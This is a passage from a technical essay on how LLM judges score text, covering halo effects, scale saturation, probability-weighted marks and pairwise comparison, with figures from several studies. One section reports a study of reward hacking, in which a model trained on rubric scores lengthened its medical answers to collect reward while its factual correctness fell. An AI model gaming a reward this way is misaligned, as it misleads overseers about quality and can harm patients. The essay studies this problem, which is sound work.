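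The influence can also run from correctness to style. If a correct answer impresses the judge, who then gives it a higher style score, that score contains some information about correctness. Choosing by style when accuracy is saturated would then do less harm than the axis's name suggests.

Measuring a halo requires removing the correlation that comes from the texts themselves. Sunkavalli did this in the essay audit by fitting a statistical model to the scores and correlating the residuals. Before this step, the correlations between trait scores were 0.48 to 0.79 for the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters on the sampled English ones. Most of this correlation reflects real differences between writers, and Sunkavalli warns that raw correlations alone are not evidence of a halo.

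The leftover correlation averaged 0.264 for the judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For the trained raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by 0.116, just over Sunkavalli's preregistered margin of 0.10, but the judges and humans had scored different essays on different traits. Sunkavalli then used 7,700 more calls to have the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed. There was no longer credible evidence that the judges had a stronger halo than trained people, and Sunkavalli leaves the question open.

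The judges still show some halo effect, as human raters often do. This doesn't support the stronger view that language models can't tell one criterion from another.

### Scoring each axis in a separate call

The usual remedy is to score each axis in a separate call, which Rao and Callison-Burch made their default because of the halo effect. Separate calls should also help because they keep each mark out of the text from which the judge predicts the next one. When a judge writes all its marks in one response, a 5 for accuracy can make a 5 for depth more likely.

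Style can still affect the mark when each axis is scored separately, because a judge that sees only the accuracy axis still reads the whole answer, including its fluent sentences and neat headings.

Feuer and colleagues tried scoring correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They conclude that the problems they found don't come from asking for all the scores at once. However, they ranked whole models that differed widely in quality. Separate calls might still do more to distinguish the axes when responses are similar in quality.

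In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, separate calls usually made the verdicts more accurate. But Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that on medical criteria, choosing separate calls or a single call changed judges' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. Separate calls are a sensible default if the developer can afford them, but both results concern accuracy rather than halo, so neither shows that separate calls prevent factor collapse.

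A developer can test whether style affects the accuracy marks by rewriting some answers in a different style, keeping every fact and step, and checking whether the marks change. Repeating the test with all the axes scored in one call and then in separate calls would show whether separating them helps. Some of the answers should start below the top mark, because a 5 can't rise.

### Selection over repeated rounds

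Choosing by style once may do little harm, but the harm can add up if the winners serve as examples for the next batch. Suppose that every text gets a 5 for accuracy and the program keeps the most polished of eight. Suppose also that polish has a correlation of −0.2 with true accuracy, perhaps because polished texts make more claims. If both qualities are normally distributed, the winner is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in polish and 0.28 below it in accuracy. If the next batch inherits half of each difference, average accuracy falls by 0.14 standard deviations per round, or 0.7 after five rounds, as long as the spread and the correlation stay the same.

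How selecting for polish affects accuracy depends on the sign of the correlation between them. Accuracy doesn't change if the two are uncorrelated, and both improve if they are positively correlated.

The decline in accuracy also has a limit. Once the judge notices errors in the texts, some texts get a 4 for accuracy and scores on that axis vary again. Because the axis has a nominal weight of 0.5, each lost mark lowers the total score substantially. How far accuracy falls before that happens depends on how serious an error must be for the judge to deduct a mark. If the judge overlooks a whole class of errors, its accuracy scores don't limit how common those errors become.

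Reinforcement learning works similarly, but changes the model's parameters instead of its examples. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of responses, so an axis on which they all get the same score has no effect on the update. Standard GRPO also divides these differences by their standard deviation. A group whose responses differ only slightly, and only in style, can therefore change the model about as much as one whose responses differ greatly in accuracy.

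### Training against a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on rubric scores for a long time. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of yes/no criteria, and an LLM judge's verdicts on these supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers separately, and its grades did not affect the training. The researchers wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward while moving away from what the reward is meant to measure.

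With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, much of the apparent progress was false. At regular checkpoints, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that the whole panel rejected. In the medical run, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

The better judge did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run that used it, a panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 on general qualities.

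| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' prompt included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This probably widened the gap in the overall ratings. It's still a reasonable instruction for medical advice, and the lower marks for factual correctness don't depend on preferring short answers.

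Mahmoud and colleagues traced the decline to what the rubrics rewarded. They sorted 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and absence-based ones, which require it to avoid something, such as an error or an invented detail. Presence-based criteria had 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based criteria had 8.6 per cent, with the rest unclassified. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

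| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and topics to mention | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

When each gain is multiplied by its weight, about three-quarters of the increase in reward came from mentioning more facts and topics, a little over a fifth from disclaimers, and about 5 per cent from the criteria for style. The model's average answer still grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, because a longer answer has more room for the facts and disclaimers that the criteria reward. Training can therefore spread a style that no axis rewards by name.

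Longer answers also contained more incorrect claims. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, the share of presence-based criteria met correlated with length (0.525), the number of claims (0.439) and the number of incorrect claims (0.204), but had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong (−0.008). The extra errors therefore seem to come with the extra claims, since each claim was about equally likely to be wrong. A long answer with more errors may still be worse for a patient than a short one with the same error rate.

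Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this part of their analysis is correlational. Length, satisfied criteria and incorrect claims all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none of them caused the others. The researchers also trained only one model per configuration, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They suggest changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults next, which would test the explanation experimentally.

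The answers showed the same pattern on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics that the training never used. Answer length grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The share of presence-based criteria met rose from 40.6 to 49.3 per cent, while the share of absence-based criteria met barely changed, from 71.2 to 70.9 per cent. The panel's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts.

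This evidence does not isolate saturation as the cause. The answers failed about half of the absence-based criteria before and after training, so the reward for avoiding faults had room to rise. Those criteria had little influence mainly because they had little nominal weight. A saturated accuracy axis would affect the reward in much the same way, because in both cases a more accurate answer earns little or no extra reward. To separate the effect of saturation from that of low weight, a researcher would have to give accuracy a large nominal weight and train two models, one with a judge that gives nearly every answer the top mark for accuracy and one with a judge that still distinguishes between answers on accuracy.

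## Finer scales and scores read from the judge's probabilities

If a judge gives nearly every text a 5, the developer can use a finer scale, such as 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, or keep the scale and compute a score from the probability the judge assigned to each mark. Both changes usually reduce ties, but they improve selection only if the newly separated texts tend to be in the right order.

### Resolution and discrimination

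Resolution is the number of different scores that occur. Adding a small random decimal to every score would raise resolution and break almost all ties, but the order within each former tie would be random, so discrimination would not improve.

A fair comparison between scales therefore counts a tie as half a correct answer, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. For the judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested, this accuracy is the average of the strict and lenient agreement reported earlier:

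$$\frac{\text{strict} + \text{lenient}}{2}.$$

The table applies the formula to eight of the twelve judges on both scales and gives the average for all twelve, in percentages.

| Judge | Ties, 1–5 | Ties, 1–10 | Accuracy, 1–5 | Accuracy, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 27.1 | 71.4 | 74.8 |
| Selene-1 70B | 43.8 | 34.0 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| GLM4 32B | 51.5 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.1 | 30.9 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
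| Phi-4 14B | 62.2 | 39.7 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.8 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 61.0 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 60.3 | 30.7 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| **All twelve judges** | **53.2** | **35.6** | **60.4** | **61.0** |

The ten-point scale halved InternLM2.5's ties, but its accuracy stayed at 51 per cent. Llama 3 70B's ties fell by 15.4 points and its strict agreement rose by 11.1 points, so a net 72 per cent of its resolved ties went to the response GPT-4 preferred. Across all twelve judges, that share was only 53 per cent.

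In this comparison, the ten-point rubric had new level descriptions as well as more marks. The ten-point prompt printed in the paper contains an instruction to give an integer between 1 and 5, but the judges evidently used the higher marks, since many of their averages were above 8. On ten collections of response pairs, with ties broken at random, seven judges were slightly more accurate with the ten-point scale, by one to three percentage points on average.

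The model of a single mark suggests why. Rounding to steps of width $w$ adds error with a variance of about $w^2/12$, provided the judge's own noise is at least about half a step. For a judge with $b = 0.5$ and $\sigma_e = 0.5$ scoring texts with $\sigma_q = 1$, unrounded scores correlate with quality at 0.71 and whole marks at 0.65, so even an infinitely fine scale would raise the correlation only slightly.

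A finer scale helps much more when a judge compresses differences but is very consistent, like the noiseless judge in the earlier example, whose scores for five different texts all rounded to 4. Even with a little noise ($b = 0.1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.05$), such a judge's unrounded scores correlate at 0.89 with quality.

Adding points to a scale doesn't automatically remove a ceiling. A ten-point scale adds scores between the 4 and 5 of a five-point scale, but none above the 5. It separates the best texts only if the judge gives some of them a 9 and others a 10.

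### One judge on thirteen scales

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then score its own answers on thirteen ranges, some conventional (such as 0 to 10) and some odd (such as −3.7 to 8.9). They told the model to give a single number without an explanation and didn't describe what any number meant.

Finer scales did not steadily lower the scores. On Arena-Hard, the converted average was about 4 points lower on the 0 to 100 scale than on the 0 to 5 scale, but it was no lower on 0 to 1000 (93.9) than on 0 to 10 (93.3). On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the average rose slightly, from 86.5 on 0 to 5 to 87.8 on 0 to 100.

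On the scale from 0 to 5, the judge gave 78.9 per cent of answers the top mark. Two answers picked at random would therefore both have the top mark about 62 per cent of the time. Many of the questions have a single correct result, so a large share of these marks may be deserved.

Scores piled up at different points when the upper limit was not a round number. On ranges one point wide with round limits, such as 6.0 to 7.0, the judge gave 77 to 82 per cent of answers the maximum score. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5 per cent of answers a score of 7.0, equivalent to 80 out of 100. On a range from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6. The judge seems to favour certain numbers, and a pile-up at 7.0 leaves texts tied just as one at the maximum does, even though higher scores are available.

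How often the judge gave the top mark also varied with the language of the prompt. On a range from 0.74 to 1.48, the judge gave English answers the top mark 33.9 per cent of the time when the prompt was in English, 14.3 per cent when it was in Chinese and 38.7 per cent when it was in Japanese.

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every permitted score, and the other told the judge to give the maximum for a perfect answer and the minimum for a completely incorrect one. They measured the share of converted scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. For MATH-500 on the range from 6.2 to 7.2, this share fell from 64.8 per cent to 25.4 with the list and to 3.2 with the instruction. For Arena-Hard it fell less, from 97.1 per cent to 93.7 with the list and to 71.6 with the instruction.

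The instruction made the scales agree by causing more answers to get the maximum score. On MATH-500, 95.4 per cent of answers got the maximum with the instruction, compared with 72.4 per cent with the list. This is useful for someone who wants comparable averages, but it would increase saturation on an axis that is already saturated.

The experiment doesn't show whether any of the scales ranks individual answers better. The closest evidence is that eight models, ranked by average score, kept the same order on all six ranges that Kim and colleagues tested, including two models only two points apart on Arena-Hard. Each average covers hundreds of answers, so the order of two answers to one question could still change with the range.

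Judges that discriminate fairly well can also show large shifts in score when the scale changes. Gemma-3-4B separated correct from incorrect answers to science and mathematics questions with an AUROC of 0.875, but 88 per cent of its converted scores changed by more than 10 points when the scale went from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48.

### Why a 0-to-5 scale can agree best with people

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models each score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They then compared the average human and model scores for each item, using an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

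The lead of the 0 to 5 scale over the 0 to 100 scale is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. With 150 items, an intraclass correlation of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.02, although using the same items on every scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 0 to 100 on a test of sentence similarity.

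People and models could use fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 4.37 on the 0-to-5 scale as easily as 87.4 on the 0-to-100 scale. The study therefore tested the range of numbers, not the number of levels. Because the students rated every item three times, the human scores also changed with the scale, so the result doesn't show whether the scale mainly affected the people or the models.

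The choice of measure matters too. For two sets of scores with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, covariance $c$ and a difference $d$ between their means, the absolute-agreement coefficient is approximately

$$\mathrm{ICC} \approx \frac{2c}{v_1 + v_2 + d^2}.$$

A constant offset enters through $d$ and lowers the coefficient, but it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose people give four texts 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 4.4. On a coarse scale, a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 4. On a fine scale, its scores convert to 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.4. The intraclass correlation with the human scores is 0.98 for the coarse scores and 0.70 for the fine ones. But the best text always has the highest fine score, while the coarse scores tie the top two texts, so a choice between them would be random.

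Absolute agreement is the relevant measure for a developer who needs scores to mean the same as a teacher's marks. For best-of-N, the relevant measure is accuracy among responses to the same prompt, with half credit for ties. Neither Kim's converted averages nor Li's agreement figures measure this accuracy, so neither study contradicts Girrbach's modest gain from a ten-point scale.

Li and colleagues also checked whether each model's scores agreed across the three scales. After conversion, the average agreement was 0.95 for judging toxic statements but 0.74 on MT-Bench. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement would appear even between two runs on the same scale. Still, a developer can't assume that scores on open-ended tasks will stay equivalent when the scale changes.

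### Computing a score from the probabilities

The judge's probabilities offer a way to increase resolution without changing the scale. The method is the probability-weighted score introduced at the start, which goes back to *G-Eval* (2023), by Liu and colleagues. It gives each text an expected mark,

$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{K} n\,p(n),$$

where $p(n)$ is the probability of mark $n$ and $K$ is the top mark.

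Suppose a judge is almost ready to give the top mark to two answers:

| | Probability of a 4 | Probability of a 5 | Most likely mark | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5 | 4.90 |
| Answer D | 0.35 | 0.65 | 5 | 4.65 |

The most likely marks tie, but the expected marks put C ahead. Averaging sampled ratings would approach the same expected marks, but a developer would need about 20 ratings of each answer before the gap of 0.25 reached two standard errors. Computing the expected mark directly takes one call per answer and removes the randomness of sampling. If the judge consistently overrates D, D's expected mark will also be too high.

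C and D illustrate the information loss that *TrustJudge* describes formally. *TrustJudge* proves that two texts with the same most likely mark can have different expected marks, but it does not prove that the difference reflects quality. Expected marks can also hide differences, because a certain 4 and an even split between 3 and 5 both give 4.0.

*TrustJudge* combines the expected mark with a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, and converts the result back to the original scale. Its printed formula applies the exponential function to probabilities, although the accompanying text specifies logits. Used literally on a five-point scale, the formula would turn a 5 with probability 1 into about 3.5.

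With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the whole method reduced conflicts between separate scores and direct comparisons from 23.3 to 14.9 per cent of pairs. Some of this reduction may come from breaking ties, because the measure counts equal scores as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner. Breaking ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts. The test set also contained equal numbers of responses at every rating level, so the experiment didn't test the method on texts crowded near the top.

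Girrbach and colleagues describe two other methods that don't use the probabilities of numerical marks. The first scores a response by the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The second uses a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the judge's activations, the numbers inside the model, just before it writes its rating. They trained the probes on responses labelled good or bad and left the judge unchanged. The labels came either from GPT-4's preferences or from the assumption that strong models write better responses than weak ones.

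### Whether the hidden differences are real

Wang and colleagues' study of judgment distributions provides the best evidence that tied marks hide usable information. They compared several ways of turning a judge's probabilities into a score, on 9-level and 99-level scales. The table shows the share of RewardBench pairs that tied when the judge wrote no explanation.

| Judge and score | 9 levels | 99 levels |
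|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely mark | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, median | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, expected mark rounded to a whole mark | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most likely mark | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, median | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected mark rounded to a whole mark | 0.26 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o's most likely marks tied slightly more often on the scale with eleven times as many levels. A preference for round numbers would explain this, since a judge that mostly gives scores like 85 and 90 makes little use of the levels between them. Similarly, Landesberg's GPT-5 judge used only about 20 of 101 possible scores. The expected mark can fall anywhere between the round numbers, so it benefits from the finer scale even after rounding.

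Accuracy followed the same pattern, with ties again earning half credit. Moving from 9 to 99 levels lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0 to 81.7 per cent with the most likely mark and raised it from 85.2 to 86.5 per cent with the rounded expected mark. With the unrounded expected mark, which already had high resolution on nine levels, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 86.7 per cent.

On nine levels, GPT-4o's most likely marks tied on 17 per cent of pairs. The expected mark favoured the better response in 72 per cent of those ties. Getting 72 per cent of them right instead of 50 per cent adds 3.7 percentage points to overall accuracy, which is nearly the whole gap between the most likely mark (84.0) and the expected mark (88.0). For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 points out of an actual gap of 7.1.

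Wang and colleagues also tried lowering a text's score when the judge gave substantial probability to marks below the expected one. This raised accuracy on RewardBench slightly, from 88.0 to 88.4 per cent for GPT-4o and from 79.3 to 79.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The distribution of the judge's probabilities may therefore help separate two texts with the same expected mark.

### Gains and failures across judges

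In Girrbach and colleagues' tests on the ten collections of pairs, the expected mark was more accurate than the ordinary ten-point mark for some judges and less accurate for others. Average accuracy rose from 74 to 80 per cent for Phi-4, from 76 to 80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78 to 82 for Selene-1 70B. It fell from 76 to 71 for Qwen2.5 72B, from 74 to 64 for Qwen3 14B and from 75 to 57 for Qwen3 32B.

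Girrbach and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 14B result to poorly calibrated probabilities. The way these models split numbers into tokens could also explain it. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so a 10 starts with the same token as a 1. If the program reads only that first token and counts it as a 1, scores would drop most for the responses the judge rates highest. That would fit the failure of all three Qwen models. A developer can rule out this problem by using a scale that ends at 9.

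Prometheus failed completely because it didn't follow the prompts to output only a mark or a "yes". But Wang and colleagues got useful expected marks from Prometheus-2-7B with a different prompt, so the failure doesn't show that the model's probabilities are uninformative.

Using the probability of "yes" as the score raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent but lowered Selene-1's from 78 to 74. Most of these scores were close to 0 or 1. They also correlated less well with five-point ratings than ordinary marks did, for example 0.53 against 0.61 for Llama. This need not matter for selection, which depends on the order of the scores and not their spacing.

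In another test, closer to best-of-N, Girrbach and colleagues collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with GPT-5-mini's. The table shows the rank correlations. The probe here was trained on GPT-4's preferences.

| Judge | Marks 1–5 | Marks 1–10 | Expected mark | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
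| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | – |
| Phi-4 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | −0.05 | 0.36 |

Going from five marks to ten changed little here, while using the expected mark improved the ranking for the three judges with usable probabilities. The probes worked for all three judges tested. Their training and test prompts were different but came from the same dataset, which probably helped, since probes trained on the strong-versus-weak labels did worse for Qwen3 14B (0.37) and Phi-4 (0.33). The reference ranking came from GPT-5-mini, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

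Selene-1 and Llama had the best expected marks in this test, even though the values varied little. This is the case of the compressed judge in the earlier model, whose small score differences remain useful as long as noise doesn't obscure them. Girrbach and colleagues suggest stretching such scores to correct their calibration. On a single axis, stretching makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change which response wins.

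### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

In Girrbach and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary prompts had the judge write feedback before its mark, while the prompts for the expected mark asked for the mark alone. The gains could therefore come from using the probabilities, leaving out the feedback, or both. Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. These are their accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent, with the judge marking on a nine-point scale.

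| Judge | With explanation: most likely mark | With explanation: expected mark | Without: most likely mark | Without: expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

For GPT-4o, using the expected mark produced most of the improvement, and the explanation made little difference. The three small judges improved most with both changes together.

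An explanation narrows the distribution over marks partly because it absorbs some of the uncertainty, as described earlier. If $s$ is the mark and $e$ the explanation, the total variance of the mark splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid e)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid e]\big).$$

The judge's probabilities after a single explanation don't reflect the variation between explanations. To include it, a developer can sample several explanations and average the expected marks that follow them, but this loses the advantage of needing only one call.

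These results don't show that reasoning generally harms judges, because all four models date from 2024 and each wrote only a brief explanation using one prompt design. Current models that reason at length may find errors that a judge would miss if it gave a mark immediately, and an expected mark can't recover a difference that the judge never detected.

### When nearly all the probability is on the top mark

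Suppose the judge is now almost certain that both answers deserve a 5. It assigns that mark a probability of 0.999 for C and 0.99 for D, with the rest on 4. The expected marks are 4.999 and 4.990, so C wins if accuracy is the only axis.

This difference has little effect on a weighted total. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5, C's lead is 0.0045. If style has a weight of 0.2 and D scores 0.1 marks higher on it, D gains 0.02 and wins, so style still decides the result even though the expected mark has broken the tie on accuracy.

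A developer can enlarge the difference by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a 5 to the probability of a 4. That gives 6.9 for C and 4.6 for D. But this enlarges meaningless differences just as much, such as those from a slight change in the prompt or from rounding in the hardware. The new scores also need new weights, because they are no longer in marks.

The meaning of such a difference is also uncertain. The probability of a 5 reflects the judge's confidence that the top mark fits, not how far the text exceeds the top anchor. A short answer with only safe claims may get a higher probability than a richer answer with one debatable sentence, even if readers prefer the richer one.

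The "yes" probabilities are somewhat encouraging. Although most were near 0 or 1, they correctly ordered 74 to 80 per cent of pairs for every judge that followed the prompt. But many of those pairs may have had one response near 0 and the other near 1. To test the method on a saturated axis, an evaluator would have to look only at pairs in which both texts have a probability above, say, 0.95 for the top mark, and check whether people prefer the text with the higher probability.

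### Judges that hide their probabilities

A developer who runs an open model can read its probabilities for all tokens. Some commercial providers return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, and others return none. A short list is usually enough for a five-point scale, but on a 99-point scale it may omit marks that together have substantial probability.

Without access to the probabilities, the developer can ask the judge for the mark repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and average the results. The average estimates the expected mark and, if the judge reasons first, also accounts for variation between its explanations. Repeated sampling becomes expensive when every mark requires a long chain of reasoning.

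Repeated sampling is least effective on a saturated axis. If the probability of a 5 is 0.999 for one answer and 0.99 for another, twenty ratings of each would all be 5s about 80 per cent of the time, and the averages would tie again.

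## Replacing scores with pairwise comparison

When a judge is almost certain that two answers both deserve the top mark, even the probabilities it assigns to the marks barely separate them. The developer can instead show the judge both answers and ask which is better. *Resorting Media Ratings* describes a program that takes this approach with human ratings, because they tend to clump at the ends of the scale. The program asks the user to compare items and works out the ratings from those comparisons.

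### Why a comparison has no top mark

The lenient judge in the earlier table gave texts E and F a 5 each, although its unrounded scores were 5.4 and 5.9. If the same judge only has to name the better text, it doesn't need to convert those scores into marks, and it picks F. Pairwise comparison can therefore distinguish between two texts even when both are far above the top anchor.

Pairwise comparison helps only if the judge's impression of a text varies with its quality, as it did when Landesberg's GPT-5 judge compared responses to which it had given the same score.

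### From wins to ratings

Single verdicts have to become ratings before anyone can rank more than two texts. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, write the probability that $i$ beats $j$ as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

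Suppose three explanations of the Moon's phases, A, B and C, all got a 5 for clarity, and the judge now compares each pair 30 times. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. An explanation's expected share of wins is its strength divided by the sum of the pair's strengths, which gives 4/6 for A against B, 2/3 for B against C and 4/5 for A against C. Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well.

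Most software reports the logarithm of the strength, $s_i = \ln p_i$, and shifts the values so that they average zero. A, B and C then get 0.69, 0 and −0.69. On the Elo scale, where a tenfold difference in strength is 400 points, A leads B by 120 points.

Thurstone's 1927 version uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve, so its formula is the same as the earlier one for discrimination.

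Pairwise comparison can also hit a ceiling. If a response wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best-fitting rating for it. If a developer compares every response with the same weak baseline, most win rates will pile up near 100 per cent, just as marks pile up at 5. To tell the good responses apart, the developer has to compare them with each other.

### Attorneys judging legal work

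*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi et al., 2025) compared pairwise and pointwise judging for bias in LLM judges. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) extended the question to human experts by having practising lawyers use both methods on the same tasks.

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. They include revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for jury selection. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria that add points for merits or subtract them for faults.

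Neither method could serve as the standard for the other, so Yang and colleagues built the differences in quality into the texts. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to make each document "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, such as precision, completeness and nuance. It wrote 50 versions at each level for each task. The researchers kept the differences small so that comparison would not be trivially easy. In a check before the study, GPT-5.4 chose the excellent version over the good one 69 times out of 100.

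For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level. Lawyers alternated methods from task to task, either scoring all three documents with the rubric or comparing the three possible pairs. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
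| Share of single judgments in the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median minutes per judgment | 1.92 | 4.73 |

Pairwise comparison was more accurate than scoring on both measures and took less than half the time. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy both exclude zero (0.494 to 1.021 for the correlation and 0.067 to 0.186 for single judgments).

### Why the two gaps differ so much

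The gap between the methods is 0.758 on rank correlation and 0.127 on the other measure, mainly because rank correlation pools many lawyers' judgments before comparing them with the intended order. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each verdict independently has a 0.669 probability of being right, the majority of 17 will be right about 93 per cent of the time. In the data, the pooled comparisons ordered a given pair of levels correctly on 83 to 97 per cent of tasks.

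Pooling helped much less with the rubric, whose average scores put a given pair in the right order on only 53 to 60 per cent of tasks. Averaging removes random differences between lawyers, but not any consistent mismatch between what the rubric rewards and the intended order.

The two scales also have different chance levels, 0 for the correlation and 0.5 for the win rate, so a win rate of 0.669 is about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. With only three levels, a single swap of two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

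A benchmark that pools hundreds of verdicts is likely to show something like the larger gap. For a developer who chooses between two documents with one comparison, the relevant figure is 0.669, which means the choice goes against the intended order about a third of the time.

### What went wrong with the rubric scores

Yang and colleagues found no general ceiling in the lawyers' rubric scores, although one would have been an obvious explanation. Points awarded for merits were spread widely over the available range at all three quality levels. The totals varied a great deal, but this had little to do with the intended quality.

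The problem is clearer on individual criteria. For every pair of documents from different levels, the researchers compared the points the lawyers had given on each criterion for a merit.

| Pair | Better document got more | Equal | Better document got fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

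About three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, including pairs in which both documents received no points, so the high tie rate is not a sign of saturation here. When the points differed, the better document received more in only 53 to 57 per cent of cases, so scoring the same criteria more finely might have added little.

Most of the criteria were relevant. Of 84 criteria in five of the rubrics, 67 dealt with one of the six qualities that the researchers had varied, though mostly with completeness. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may find relative judgments easier, or that they recognise qualities such as persuasive force that a rubric's author finds hard to list. They also accept that different rubrics might have done better.

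### How much of the advantage was length

The excellent documents were typically almost twice as long as the intermediate ones. The longer document came from the higher level in 99.3 per cent of pairs, so a judge that always chose the longer document would have been more accurate than every lawyer in the study.

Yang and colleagues went back to 12 of the lawyers to find out how much length mattered. They kept the excellent document from a pair the lawyer had already judged and generated a new version of the weaker one, this time longer than the excellent document. Across 300 such pairs, the lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7 per cent of the time, down from 70.3 per cent, and more often than not preferred the one meant to be worse.

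A simple model separates the two influences. Let $L$ be the advantage that comes with being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437,$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About 66 per cent of the preference for excellent documents therefore went with length. The estimate is rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6 to 57 per cent.

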